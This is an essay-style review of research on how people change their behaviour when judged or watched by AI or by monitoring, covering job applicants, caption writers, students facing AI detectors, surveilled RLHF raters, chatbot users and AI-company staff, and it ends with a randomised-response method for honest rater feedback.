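| 278 freelancers applying for a real job as an event planner | Self-rating from 1 (intuitive) to 7 (analytical) | 4.41 | 4.02 |
| 513 people imagining a college application | Agreement with analytical statements (1 to 7) | 6.00 | 5.59 |
| The same 513 people | Agreement with intuitive statements (1 to 7) | 4.20 | 4.82 |
| 1,789 people applying to join a research pool | Combined rank of four analytical attributes (lower means more analytical) | 16 | 18 |

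The study of freelancers provides the weakest evidence. The researchers alternated their invitations instead of randomising them, and they asked applicants to describe themselves "to convince" the AI or the recruiter, which practically invited them to adapt to whichever was judging them.

The research pool is a better test because getting in depended on the answers. Participants ranked eight attributes, four analytical and four intuitive, by how well each described them. The ranks of the four analytical attributes can total anywhere from 10 to 26, with 18 meaning an even mix. The typical person facing a human assessor gave an even mix, while the typical person facing an algorithm ranked the analytical attributes higher by two places in total. Even here, people only had to say they were analytical, not solve a problem analytically.

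People also polish their answers for human assessors. In another study, participants' self-descriptions averaged 5.42 on the analytical statements when they expected no assessment, 5.60 when they expected a human assessor, and 5.85 when they expected an AI.

In the University of St.Gallen's *Artificial intelligence assessment changes human behaviour* (2025), De Bellis says that people become what they believe AI wants to see, and "in the process, our humanity is lost." The shift was about half a point or less on a seven-point scale, which hardly supports that claim.

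### Changing the belief

The researchers think people adapt because they believe AI rewards analytical traits. The 513 participants who imagined applying to college did hold this belief. When asked whether their assessor put analytical attributes ahead of intuitive ones, they gave an average rating of 5.79 out of 7 for the AI and 4.19 for the person. But they described themselves in the same survey, so the correlation between their beliefs and their self-descriptions doesn't establish which came first.

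Two further experiments with the research pool changed the belief directly. In one, with 2,321 people, some of those facing an algorithm first wrote why their expectations about its strengths might be wrong. They then gave analytical attributes a typical combined rank of 20, the same as people facing a human assessor, while others facing the algorithm gave them 18. In the other, with 2,370 people, some read that it was wrong to think an algorithm couldn't process emotions, and wrote a reason why it might focus on emotions and intuition. They gave analytical attributes a combined rank of 21, compared with 20 for people facing a human assessor, so they presented themselves as more intuitive than that group did.

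This is good evidence that beliefs about the assessor drive the effect, but the writing tasks probably did more than change beliefs. In a pretest, the first task closed only about half of the gap between people's beliefs about algorithms and about humans, yet in the experiment it closed the whole gap in behaviour. The second task brought beliefs level with those about a human assessor, but behaviour shifted further than it did with a human assessor. Someone who has just written about emotion and intuition may have those words in mind, or take them as a hint. The writing also drove people away, with 196 dropping out of the group that had to write in the first experiment, compared with 27 and 28 in the others. Comparison groups that wrote about something neutral would have helped.

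Employers often say that AI screens applicants but a human makes the final decision. When Goergen and colleagues told people this, the rank was 19, compared with 18 for an algorithm alone and 20 for a human.

These effects do not depend on whether the belief is true. Telling applicants what the software measures would correct a false belief but also show them what to fake.

### What the 27% means

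Some participants described themselves twice, at least four days apart, once for an AI and once for a person. Goergen and colleagues imagined an employer who hires everyone scoring above 6 out of 7 on the analytical statements. They calculated that 27% of participants would get the job only if an AI assessed them.

The cut-off of 6 is an assumption. People who switched assessors averaged 6.00 for the AI and 5.52 for the person, so a small shift was enough to move many of them across the cut-off. The researchers report similar patterns with other cut-offs. A bigger assumption is that the employer takes the self-descriptions at face value and considers nothing else.

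The 27% also includes some ordinary variation. Someone who scores 5.8 on Monday and 6.2 on Friday could pass the cutoff on only one of those days, even with the same assessor. The figure also leaves out people who would get the job only with a human assessor, so it is not a net change.

Most employers have a limited number of places. If every applicant faces the same AI and scores half a point higher, an employer with ten places hires the same ten people as before. AI assessment changes who gets hired only to the extent that some applicants adapt to it more than others.

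### Longer captions for ChatGPT

Almog and colleagues studied what people produce for an AI judge rather than how they describe themselves. In November 2024 they paid 208 people in the United States to caption 20 pictures of daily life, such as a vendor squeezing oranges. Captions had to be 150 to 400 characters long, and the judge would consider whether they were interesting, effortful and accurate. Half the participants knew ChatGPT would judge their captions, and half expected a graduate to do it. A caption earned a dollar if its judge put it in the top 30% for that picture.

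ChatGPT and three graduate students later graded all the captions from both groups on a scale from 0 to 9.

| | Expected ChatGPT | Expected a human |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 251 characters | 229 characters |
| Average time per caption | 85 seconds | 94 seconds |
| Captions with pasted text | 20.1% | 10.4% |
| Average grade from ChatGPT | 6.05 | 6.32 |
| Average grade from the graduate students | 5.07 | 4.97 |

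ChatGPT gave lower grades to the people who wrote for it, but the graduate students gave those people slightly higher grades. The finding that quality fell on both sets of grades comes from comparing captions of equal length. Captions written for ChatGPT were 22 characters longer. The students gave about one point more for every 100 extra characters, so their grades should have risen by 0.22 points, but they rose by only 0.10. ChatGPT gave about half a point more per 100 characters, so its grades should have risen by 0.11 points, but they fell by 0.27.

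Whether this makes the work worse depends on what the employer wants. People wrote longer captions because of the AI judge, so adjusting for length removes part of the judge's effect. An employer who wants detail might prefer the longer captions.

Almog and colleagues suspect that people kept their captions short for human judges because they expected humans to like concise writing. If so, the writers were wrong, because length raised the human judges' grades twice as much as it raised ChatGPT's.

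Pasting is a sign that people used outside help, possibly from AI. But just 26 participants, who each pasted text in at least 18 of the 20 rounds, account for about three-quarters of all pasted captions. If chance put a few more of them in the ChatGPT group, that could explain much of the difference.

### Why a lenient grader would not matter

People might put less care into work for an AI because they expect it to be generous. Payment by rank rules this out. If every caption graded 7 or higher earned a dollar, someone who expected generous grades could stop as soon as her caption seemed good enough. With payment by rank, she has to beat other captions that the same judge grades. Suppose a lenient judge adds *k* points to every grade. A caption that deserves *g*₁ beats one that deserves *g*₂ if

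*g*₁ + *k* > *g*₂ + *k*.

The *k* cancels out, so leniency changes neither her chance of a dollar nor what she gains from extra effort.

She might still believe that ChatGPT is a careless grader. If it can hardly tell a good caption from a mediocre one, the ranking is partly random, and extra effort helps her less. A judge that gave everyone full marks would have the same effect, because the researchers broke ties at the cut-off by drawing lots.

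Pride may also be a factor. People with a human judge said that high scores made them happier, regardless of the money, than people with an AI judge did (4.41 versus 4.09 out of 5). A role for pride would also fit Schlund and Zitek's finding that participants came up with fewer ideas when they thought an AI was supervising them.

Employers may accept somewhat worse captions anyway. Grading everything with ChatGPT cost $11.67, plus a day of programming, while the graduate students cost $6,480.

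### People who do not apply

Irlenbusch, Rau and Rilke (2026), in *Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency*, studied whether AI judges discourage people from applying. In their online experiment, 1,191 people in the United Kingdom did sums and then wrote a short job application about their motivation, strategy and how well they thought they had done. A human employer and OpenAI's GPT-4o each scored the application from 1 to 10, whether or not the person later applied.

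Participants then decided whether to apply under four arrangements. Applying paid £16 if their application ranked first in a group of four and nothing otherwise, while staying out paid a certain £4. If *p* is a person's chance of coming first, applying pays more on average when

16 × *p* > 4, or *p* > 25%.

The average chance in a group of four is also a quarter, so even a small loss of confidence could lead a typical candidate to stay out.

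| Who scores the application | Women who applied | Men who applied |
|---|---|---|
| A human | 33.4% | 33.1% |
| A human who has seen the AI's score | 31.0% | 32.4% |
| The AI, after seeing the human's score | 29.8% | 31.0% |
| The AI | 28.8% | 30.0% |

Applications fell by 4.6 percentage points among women and 3.2 among men when the AI alone was in charge. Irlenbusch and colleagues conclude that the effect is stronger for women, but chance could easily produce a 1.4-point difference in a sample of this size.

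The fall in applications was clearest among people who had earlier turned down the chance to compete for higher pay in the arithmetic task. In this group, the share of women who applied fell from 23.4% with a human evaluator to 19.2% with the AI, and the share of men fell from 20.3% to 15.8%. Irlenbusch and colleagues emphasise the women, who they say apply least often, but by their own figures the men applied less often in both cases.

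The non-competitive women received the best average score from the AI, 6.24, although they had expected only 5.86. Competitive women averaged 6.16, non-competitive men 4.86 and competitive men 4.71. In the researchers' tests, the non-competitive women's lead over the men was only weakly significant. With hundreds of people in most groups, a lead of about 1.4 points should be far too large to be due to chance, so the averages or the tests probably contain an error, and the size of the women's advantage is uncertain.

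All four groups expected the AI to score them about 0.7 points lower than a human would. That alone is no reason not to apply, because a judge who is equally harsh to everyone leaves the ranking unchanged, just as an equally lenient one does in the caption experiment. A candidate would have to believe that the AI would mark her down more than her rivals. The fall in applications was just as large after accounting for people's expected scores and attitudes to AI. People reported these beliefs only after deciding whether to apply, so the result is not conclusive, but it suggests that much of the reluctance was *u*, the unease at being read, rather than a calculation about winning.

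Field evidence suggests the opposite. Irlenbusch and colleagues cite research by Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci on hiring in the technology industry, where the prospect of AI assessment more than doubled the share of women among the top applicants. Women there expected an AI to be less prejudiced than a human recruiter. In the British experiment, telling evaluators the candidates' gender made no detectable difference to who applied, so participants may not have been worried about prejudice. Whether AI assessment discourages women from applying probably depends on how they expect a human evaluator to treat them.

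### A warning about AI detection

Almog and colleagues asked their caption writers whether they had used a tool like ChatGPT, and 13 of the 208 said yes. They then offered a dollar for correctly predicting whether detection software would flag any of their captions, and 29 predicted that it would. The prediction question resembles the bogus pipeline, except that the software was real. But the 29 may include writers who hadn't used such a tool and expected a false alarm.

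In *Can Humans Detect AI?*, Tabach (2026) tested whether a warning about AI detection software changes how people write. He asked 21 people to write short opinion pieces on remote work and gave them all a chatbot to help. Twelve of them saw a notice saying that an AI detection tool would analyse their text and that the score would be included in the research data. The notice mentioned no penalty.

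Warned writers spent about two minutes longer on each piece and exchanged more messages with the chatbot. But in both groups, the typical submission closely matched something the chatbot had written. A few warned writers ignored the chatbot and did the work themselves.

Tabach then showed 251 judges pairs of texts, one from each group, and asked which one a human had written. They chose the warned writer's text 54% of the time. He calculates that chance would produce such a result about twice in 10,000 experiments. But he acknowledges that this treats the 1,999 judgements as independent when they concern only 41 texts. One warned writer who never used the chatbot wrote two of the most convincing texts, and without that person the figure drops to 52%. The experiment is at most weak evidence that a warning makes writing seem more human.

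Tabach compares this with software that detects plagiarism. In one study of medical students, plagiarism fell from 21% to 2% after their school introduced such software along with penalties. At the University of Botswana, a warning about the software reduced plagiarism from 20.5% to 16.2%. Those students knew they had to avoid copying, whereas someone who fears an AI detector has to guess which of her own sentences sound artificial.

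### How accurate the detectors are now

AI detectors got a bad reputation early on. *Group-Differentiated Discourse on Generative AI in High School Education* (2026) cites research in which detectors flagged more than 60% of English test essays by non-native speakers as AI-generated, compared with less than 10% of essays by native speakers.

The best commercial detectors now rarely mislabel human writing as AI-generated. The research organisation Epoch AI tested three of them on human writing, plain AI writing and AI imitations of particular authors. The Decoder reports that Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 495 human passages, all written before ChatGPT appeared, while Originality.ai flagged 19, or 3.8%. Each detector missed at most 0.7% of the texts AI wrote from a simple prompt, but missed more of those that imitated an author's style.

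*Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) reports a larger test, in which Pangram raised one false alarm among 5,000 scientific abstracts, a rate of 0.02%. Pangram also missed between 26.5% (social sciences) and 45.2% (health sciences) of the abstracts that an AI had rewritten. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026) reports that general-purpose AI models can also detect AI-written text with near-zero false alarm rates, although the rates rise on newer texts. One of these models costs $27 per 1,000 documents, compared with $376 for Pangram.

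Other detectors are much worse. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 publicly available detectors on academic papers that non-native speakers had written before ChatGPT, and the false alarm rates ranged from 0% to 100%. BFI's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a University of Chicago brief, also found near-zero error rates for Pangram but false alarm rates of up to 78% for open-source detectors.

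A small difference in the false-alarm rate matters to a student who hands in many assignments. If she writes 40 during her degree, each with the same independent chance of a false alarm, her chance of at least one is 0.8% at a rate of 0.02% and 79% at a rate of 3.8%. The rate also depends on which labels teachers treat as an alarm. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found very few false alarms among essays from before ChatGPT when only the label "AI" counted, but considerably more when "mixed" counted too.

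Students who disguise AI text face much less risk than those who paste it unchanged. According to *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), two commercial detectors caught less than 4% of AI text after another program had disguised it, and they often flagged abstracts that an AI had only polished. By the deterrence formula given at the start, a student avoids almost the whole expected penalty by being honest when the detection rate is 99% and the false alarm rate is close to zero, but she avoids very little if she could instead disguise the text and cut the detection rate to 4%.

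### Simpler words and screen recordings

Some students who write their own work change it for fear that a checker will flag it as AI. In Techdirt (2026), a parent describes a child's essay that a checker rated "18% AI written". The score fell to 0% when the child replaced "devoid" with "without". The child spent an afternoon removing words and testing sentences, and learned to write less creatively. In GovTech's *I Dumbed Down My Essay to Avoid Appearance of AI*, a private-school student in New York state says he swapped in simpler words after a checker rated his own paper 38% AI.

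The rule for speaking or staying silent may explain why an honest student might give up a word so easily. Suppose a false accusation would hurt her 5,000 times as much as using "devoid" would help her. She should drop the word if she thinks it adds more than 0.02 percentage points to her chance of being accused. That is as much as Pangram's entire false alarm rate in the test on abstracts. Even a very good detector may therefore lead her to avoid some words, unless she knows which detector her school uses and trusts it.

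An accusation can do serious harm. The Star's *A new headache for honest students* (2025), a New York Times report, describes Leigh Burrell, a student at the University of Houston-Downtown who received a zero on an assignment worth 15% of her final grade because her professor believed a chatbot had written it. According to the report, some students now record their screens for hours while they do their homework. A recording reduces *s*, the harm from a flag, because the student can show how she wrote the text, though it doesn't make a false alarm less likely. It also lets her keep her best words, but she has to record everything she does.

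Others pay to check their work before they submit it. Even honest students often spend $10 to $20 a month on such tools, according to The Star's *Student cheating is becoming impossible to detect in an AI era* (2026). But work that passes one detector may fail another. Park and colleagues compared papers before and after professional editors had revised them. Among papers from before ChatGPT, editing cut one detector's false alarm rate from 16.7% to 7.6% but raised another's from 25.2% to 31.6%. A student who rewrites a paragraph of her own work until her checker passes it could therefore make her teacher's detector more likely to flag it.

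The worry is common, although surveys don't show how many honest students act on it. In a survey commissioned by Studiosity, which sells support services to students, three-quarters of British students who use AI said they feel stressed that a detector will wrongly flag their work (Times Higher Education, *Fear of being flagged by AI detectors drives stress among students*, 2026). In the same survey, 81% of students in the United Arab Emirates reported such stress (Canadian University Dubai, *Scared of tech?*, 2026). The British figure covers only students who use AI, and some of them may fear a correct accusation more than a false one.

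To measure the effect on writing, a university could randomly assign courses to announce either that they use a detector or that they don't. It would then compare vocabulary between the two groups, using only students whose drafts show that they wrote the work themselves. Both groups would have to hand in drafts, because collecting them is another form of monitoring.

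## Honest feedback for the oversight of AI systems

Developers depend on people's judgements of AI systems to find and correct mistakes. Paid raters compare a chatbot's answers and mark the ones they find wrong or harmful. Users click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and developers study their conversations to see what goes wrong in ordinary use. Staff notice problems that outsiders can't see, and may report them to a manager or a regulator. If these people hide what they think because they feel watched, developers and regulators get a misleading picture of the AI.

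In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers use people's ratings of a chatbot's answers to train a second model, the reward model, which predicts how a person would rate an answer. The reward model grades many more answers than people could, and the developers adjust the chatbot to earn high grades. Feedback from users also informs the reward model in later rounds, according to *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). If raters keep their objections to themselves, the reward model will give good grades to answers they privately disliked.

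### Raters who work under tracking software

Outlier, a platform owned by the American company Scale AI, has more than 900,000 freelancers who write prompts and rank chatbots' answers. On 27 October 2026 noyb, a privacy group in Vienna, filed five complaints about Outlier in four European countries, which it describes in *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*. The complaints allege that up to 19 trackers follow people as they work, and that data including keystrokes and mouse movements is recorded every few seconds. Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report, adds that researchers found the data could be turned into a video replaying a whole work session.

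Scale AI calls the claims unfounded and says it discloses its practices and asks workers for consent. No regulator had ruled on the complaints when Rijo (2026) reported them in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*.

Other companies monitor the people who train their AI. In July 2025 Business Insider reported that xAI had told the tutors for its chatbot Grok to install the tracking software Hubstaff, in some cases on their own computers. After Business Insider asked about this, xAI let tutors who were waiting for a company computer delay the installation. Katya, a former freelance journalist, received a job offer from Mercor, another supplier of training data, that also required monitoring software. She accepted at once because she needed the money. Her story appears in *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026), an article on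 the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网).

Most of the workers in that article asked for pseudonyms because they feared retaliation. This shows that they were careful about what they told a journalist, but not that they changed their ratings. Evidence about the ratings is scarce. *Engineered precarities* (2026), a report from the German development agency GIZ, draws on more than 35 expert interviews and warns of intrusive monitoring and harsh discipline in data work. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) reviews the psychological strain on such workers, but most of its evidence comes from content moderation, and it notes that direct evidence from people who rank chatbots' answers is limited.

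Time pressure, as well as fear, can lead to bad ratings. In interviews for a report on Outlier, 35 workers said they usually had about twenty minutes for a task and received half the pay if they took longer. One former worker told IrpiMedia, for its Italian investigation *Sfruttati e sorvegliati* (2026), that she rushed through each task because others would otherwise take the next one. A worker in a rush may approve a harmful answer because she has only skimmed it.

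The claim that tracking makes ratings less honest is an inference from other settings. We lack an experiment in which a random half of raters are told that managers can see their individual ratings, and both halves then rate the same answers. Even the direction of the effect is uncertain. A rater who thinks the client wants a high score may keep quiet about a harmful answer, though Katya did not know who the client was. A rater who fears missing something may mark harmless answers as harmful.

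### When three in ten objectors stay quiet

In a made-up example, 300 of 1,000 raters find an answer harmful, but 90 of them give it the favourable rating they think their employer expects. Only 210 report the harm, so the developer sees that 21% of raters object instead of 30%.

Hiring more raters makes the developer's figure more precise without correcting the error. With 1,000 raters, the reported share will usually fall within about 2.5 percentage points of 21%, and with 100,000, within a quarter of a point.

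Adding raters can make a decision worse. Suppose 60% of all raters find an answer harmful, but 30% of those raters hide their view. Only 42% of all raters then report harm. If the developer rejects an answer when most of a randomly chosen panel calls it harmful, a larger panel is more likely to wrongly accept this one, even though a larger panel of honest raters would be more likely to reject it.

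| Size of panel | Chance of rejecting the answer if all raters are honest | Chance if 30% of objectors stay quiet |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 68% | 35% |
| 101 | 98% | 5% |

Training depends largely on comparisons between answers, so it also matters whether raters withhold objections equally across answers. Suppose 30% of raters find answer A harmful and 24% find answer B harmful. If three in ten objectors stay quiet about both, the reported shares are 21% and about 17%, and B still appears safer. If they stay quiet only about A, perhaps because it praises the client's products, the reported shares are 21% and 24%, and the reward model learns to prefer A even though more raters find it harmful.

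A developer who knew that 30% of objectors were staying quiet could divide the reported 21% by 0.7 to get the true share of raters who found the answer harmful. But if anywhere from 10% to 50% of objectors could be staying quiet, the true share could be anywhere from 23% to 42%.

### What users tell a chatbot

People who use chatbots tend to doubt that their conversations are private. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) surveyed 300 people, who on average disagreed that their chats would stay private. Their average answer when asked whether they had privacy concerns about their ChatGPT conversations was 63.6, on a scale where 50 was neutral.

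Their doubts are reasonable. In May 2025 an American court hearing a copyright case brought by the New York Times ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted, which the company normally erased within 30 days. The order applied to new conversations until late September, so during those months many people who pressed "delete" wrongly believed their chats would soon be erased. In August 2025 OpenAI also said that human reviewers looked at conversations in which users seemed to be planning to harm others, and could refer imminent threats of serious physical harm to the police. It said it was not referring cases of self-harm at the time. Paid raters may read ordinary conversations too. One of Katya's later tasks was assessing chats with real users, many of whom seemed to be practising English in Malaysia and Vietnam.

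But people who doubt that chats are private may still share sensitive information. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026), ten people did tasks with a chatbot. Eight showed no sign of thinking about privacy and shared most of the sensitive information in their material. One sometimes left out details the task did not need, and one hardly used the chatbot.

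When the researchers added a panel that pointed out sensitive details, participants began to remove or disguise those details but made little effort to protect any it had not flagged. Ten participants are far too few to estimate how common this is, but the pattern resembles the reminder experiments in Switzerland, where a prompt affected behaviour more than a general belief did. It also suggests that people use a visible detector as a guide to what they need to hide.

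Other research has found that some people worry too little about what chatbots can access, and that others worry but keep using them. *PrivacySIM* (2026) summarises a survey in which many participants underestimated how much chatbots in group chats could access, including deleted messages. Even participants who knew a lot about this access typically kept using the chatbots because they were useful.

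More is at stake for women who ask chatbots about abortion in the United States, where the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to it in 2022. Some participants in *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) feared that the government could subpoena their conversations or that the chatbot would flag them. According to the study, the worry about privacy law is well founded, because the American law that protects medical records does not cover general-purpose chatbots. Yet participants also said they shared more about themselves with chatbots than with other tools, because the chatbots asked follow-up questions and seemed attentive.

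A subpoena is a more realistic fear than an automatic report to the police, at least under the policy OpenAI described in 2025, which concerned threats to other people. A woman who can't tell the two risks apart may avoid the subject, or ask about it as if for a friend in another state. She could then get an answer that is wrong for her own state. A developer who read the conversation would see a good answer to the question she typed, and would have nothing to read if she avoided chatbots altogether.

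Researchers could measure how often this happens by telling a random group of users about data retention or police referral and comparing what they ask with what other users ask. Until then, the evidence shows that many people worry about their chats and some fear serious consequences, but not how much these fears distort the conversations developers learn from.

### Staff who see a problem

Employees can report things that never appear in a rating or a chat, such as a safety test the company skipped. Some now work under close monitoring. In April 2026 Meta began recording keystrokes, mouse clicks and screen contents on its American employees' work computers to train AI agents. When an employee asked about opting out, Meta's chief technology officer replied that there was "no option to opt out of this on your work provided laptop", according to Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job*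 (2026). Meta said it did not use the data for any other purpose.

More than 1,800 employees signed a petition against the recording, so the recording did not silence everyone. But signing a petition with many colleagues is safer than reporting a safety problem alone. We also can't tell from the petition how many people wanted to sign but were afraid to.

The Next Web's *Meta's employee mouse-click tracking tool is collecting EU data* (2026) describes internal documents, first reported by Reuters, showing that Meta's tracking programme also captured emails and chats between American employees and their European colleagues. An engineer in Dublin who thought the programme covered only Americans might write candidly to a colleague in California without realising that it would record her words too.

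Companies have also punished, or appeared to punish, workers who complained. SOMO, a Dutch research group that studies multinational companies, cites media reports from September 2025 that GlobalLogic workers who had been improving Google's Gemini models lost their jobs after raising concerns about pay and conditions. A colleague who had noticed a dangerous answer from the AI might decide it was better to say nothing, even though the workers' complaints were not about AI safety.

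California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, prohibits the largest AI developers from punishing certain employees who report serious dangers. It also requires these developers to provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. The protection covers only employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. It applies mainly to catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage. It would not protect a freelancer who reports a chatbot for giving bad medical advice, because the freelancer is not an employee and the danger is not catastrophic.

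The European Union's rules cover more people. From August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive applies to breaches of its AI Act, and the directive protects freelancers and subcontractors' staff as well as employees. In November 2025, the EU's AI Office opened an encrypted channel where people can report breaches anonymously and receive replies. Under the directive, an Outlier worker in Italy could have legal protection that a freelancer doing the same job in California lacks under the state's AI law. Both would still have to know which complaints qualify, and a rater's opinion that an answer is harmful is not usually evidence that anyone broke the law.

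In the rule for speaking or staying silent, a ban on retaliation lowers *s*, the harm from being identified, while an anonymous channel lowers *q*, the believed chance of being identified. Neither works unless people believe in it. An anonymous form does little to reassure someone who fills it in on a laptop that records her screen. It also helps little if only four people knew about the problem, because her manager can narrow the source to those four.

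The cases of retaliation and the evidence from other workplaces make it likely that some AI company employees have kept quiet about safety problems, but there is no good count of how many. No experiment shows whether the new laws make employees more willing to report such problems.

### Emergency doctors and tennis umpires

Observation can distort what an AI system learns even if nobody asks the people being observed for their opinion. Some hospitals now use cameras and microphones to record the resuscitation of children, partly so that AI can document the treatment and learn from it. In *Who Is in the Room?*, De Masi, Manzano and colleagues (2026) ask whether such a system would learn how doctors and nurses really work or how they work when recorded.

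In one comparison of hand hygiene, hospital staff cleaned their hands 3.75 times an hour when someone was observing them and 1.48 times when nobody was. If a hospital observed its staff for a tenth of their working hours and trained an AI only on those hours, the AI would learn that staff clean their hands 3.75 times an hour, while the average over all hours would be about 1.7. A perfect camera would not correct the error, because staff really did clean their hands that often while it was on.

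The extra hand washing benefits patients, but it causes a problem when the hospital uses the AI's picture of normal care for something else, such as predicting infections on wards that nobody observes.

Recording could also make care worse. De Masi and colleagues worry that staff might avoid an unusual but appropriate treatment, or choose what looks good in the records over what they judge clinically better. The unusual treatment would then rarely appear in the recordings used to train an AI, much as managers in the Chinese phone factory never saw the workers' faster methods. If that AI later advised doctors, it might steer them away from the treatment even when no camera was running.

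The paper is a position paper with no new data, so it does not show that recording has biased a medical AI. The hand hygiene figures come from observation by people, and a review that De Masi and colleagues cite found that participants reported changing their behaviour less often for cameras than for human observers. There is other evidence that doctors are uneasy about recordings. In one survey, about half opposed recording their encounters with patients, many because they feared lawsuits. But during a resuscitation, when seconds count, staff may forget the camera.

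Professional tennis offers evidence from real decisions made under an accurate monitor. From 2006, leading tournaments let players challenge a call and have it checked by Hawk-Eye, which uses several cameras to calculate where the ball landed, typically to within a few millimetres. If its result differed from the umpire's call, the call was overturned in front of the crowd. David Almog, Romain Gauriot, Lionel Page and Daniel Martin reported in 2024 that umpires made fewer mistakes overall after these reviews began. They also became more likely to call balls in, which reduced wrong "out" calls but increased wrong "in" calls.

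The researchers think umpires especially disliked being overruled after wrongly calling a ball out, because that call stops play and may deny a player a point she was about to win. When in doubt, they therefore let play continue. Monitoring made the umpires more accurate but also shifted their errors in one direction. As Almog and colleagues note in their later paper on captions, nobody had formally assessed the calls before Hawk-Eye, so the study can't separate the effect of being judged by a machine from the effect of being judged at all.

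A similar shift could easily go unnoticed among raters. Suppose a company checks their work with accurate software and overrules them more visibly when they call a good answer harmful than when they miss a harmful one. Raters might then approve more harmful answers while making fewer mistakes in total, and a manager who tracked only the overall error rate would see an improvement.

### The case for checking raters

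Developers can reply that unmonitored raters may not do the work. Online workers often earn more by finishing sooner, and a chatbot can now do much of their job in seconds. Almog and colleagues cite an estimate that about 30% of participants in an online summarising task used a language model. Restricting copying and pasting cut that share by half.

Delegating answers to AI can distort feedback as much as fear can. In the earlier example, 30% of 1,000 raters find an answer harmful. If none of them is afraid but a random 300 let an AI answer for them, and the AI always calls the answer harmless, only 30% of the other 700 will report harm. That is 210 raters, so the developer again sees 21%. The developer can't tell from this figure alone whether raters are afraid or delegating, and the two problems need opposite remedies. Less monitoring might encourage frightened raters to give their own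 opinion, but it would also let the others keep delegating.

A developer can partly avoid this dilemma by checking whether raters do the work but not what they think. For example, it might include an answer that places Paris in Spain and see whether the rater notices. It can also restrict pasting without hinting at which opinions are welcome, although this does little when a rater only has to click on the better of two answers. Test questions like the one about Paris need undisputed answers. If the developer also tests raters on whether a joke about religion is offensive, and lowers the scores of those who disagree with the official answer, raters will soon learn to give the expected rating.

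Constantly recording raters' keystrokes and screens seems a poor compromise. It may show that a rater has pasted in text or left her desk, but it can't show whether she believes the rating she gives, and it gives her a reason to think that her employer can trace every opinion back to her.

### Anonymity, appeals and independent channels

The simplest way to make honesty safer is to separate ratings from names. In *Label from Somewhere* (2026), researchers asked people who label data for AI to reflect on how their background affected their judgements. One said he felt much more comfortable entering personal details alone at his computer. Another was uneasy until she heard that Prolific, the platform that had recruited her, would not share her data. The reassurance worked, unlike the promise of encryption in Kazakhstan. But each account comes from a single interview, and a British volunteer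 on a research platform has much less to fear than someone in Kazakhstan.

Full anonymity makes it hard to find careless raters, pay people for good work or ask them what they meant. A developer could let a contractor keep the names and receive only ratings labelled with ID numbers. But the contractor often assigns the tasks and can dismiss people, so raters may fear it more than they fear the developer. To protect raters from both, an outside body would have to hold the list that matches ID numbers to names and release it only for agreed reasons, such as suspected fraud.

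Raters can be given a way to appeal without hiding anyone's identity. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public collection of human judgements on AI answers, recruited raters through Scale AI and Translated. It reports that Translated's raters can contest bad reviews and disciplinary decisions and can reach a human representative. If raters trust that process, they have less reason to give the answer they think reviewers expect. But an appeal takes time, and someone who earns a few dollars per task may find it easier to agree with the reviewer from the start.

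De Masi and colleagues propose a different kind of separation for hospitals. Doctors and nurses would control the recordings and review them as a team, and the hospital could not use them to measure performance or train AI without separate consent. This should make staff less guarded, because a recorded mistake would not automatically reach their employer. It would also shrink the training data and might bias it, since teams may be most willing to share cases that went well.

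Independent channels, such as the one at the EU's AI Office, suit people with a specific problem to report. They bypass the manager who might retaliate, and investigators can ask for details. But they depend on people deciding to come forward, so a regulator who receives ten reports can't tell whether ten people saw a problem or a thousand did and 990 kept quiet.

### Letting chance hide the answer

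The randomised response technique from the smoking study could let raters object without being identified as objectors. In the version that the statistician Stanley Warner published in 1965, the alternative to the sensitive question is its opposite rather than a harmless question.

Each rater privately rolls a ten-sided die. If it shows 1 to 7, she answers the question "Did you find this answer harmful?" If it shows 8 to 10, she answers "Did you find this answer harmless?" She reports only "yes" or "no", so nobody else knows which question she answered.

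Let *p* be the chance of getting the direct question, here 0.7, and let *h* be the unknown share of raters who find the answer harmful. A "yes" can come from a rater who found it harmful and got the direct question, or from one who found it harmless and got the opposite question. The share who say yes, *r*, is therefore

*r* = *p* × *h* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *h*).

Multiplying this out gives *r* = (2*p* − 1) × *h* + 1 − *p*, and solving for *h* gives

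*h* = (*r* + *p* − 1) / (2*p* − 1).

If 42% of raters say yes, the estimate is (0.42 + 0.7 − 1) / (1.4 − 1) = 0.12 / 0.4, or 30%. The developer recovers the true share in the earlier example if everyone follows the instructions.

The method protects each rater because a "yes" is ambiguous. Of the 420 people in 1,000 who say yes, 210 found the answer harmful and got the direct question, and 210 found it harmless and got the opposite one. A manager who sees a "yes" would therefore estimate a 50% chance that the rater found the answer harmful. The protection is incomplete, because the manager would have assumed only 30% without seeing the "yes". Moving *p* closer to one half protects raters more but adds more random noise to the result.

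| Chance of the direct question (*p*) | Chance that a rater who says yes found the answer harmful | Standard error of the estimate with 1,000 raters |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (ordinary question, honest answers) | 100% | 1.4 points |
| 90% | 79% | 1.9 points |
| 70% | 50% | 3.9 points |
| 60% | 39% | 7.9 points |

At *p* = 0.5 the method fails completely, because half of the raters say yes whatever they think. At 0.7, a developer needs about seven times as many raters to match the precision of an ordinary question answered honestly. With fewer than about 170 raters, the ordinary question would typically come closer to the truth even if 30% of objectors stayed quiet, because the method would add more error through noise than it removed by reducing bias.

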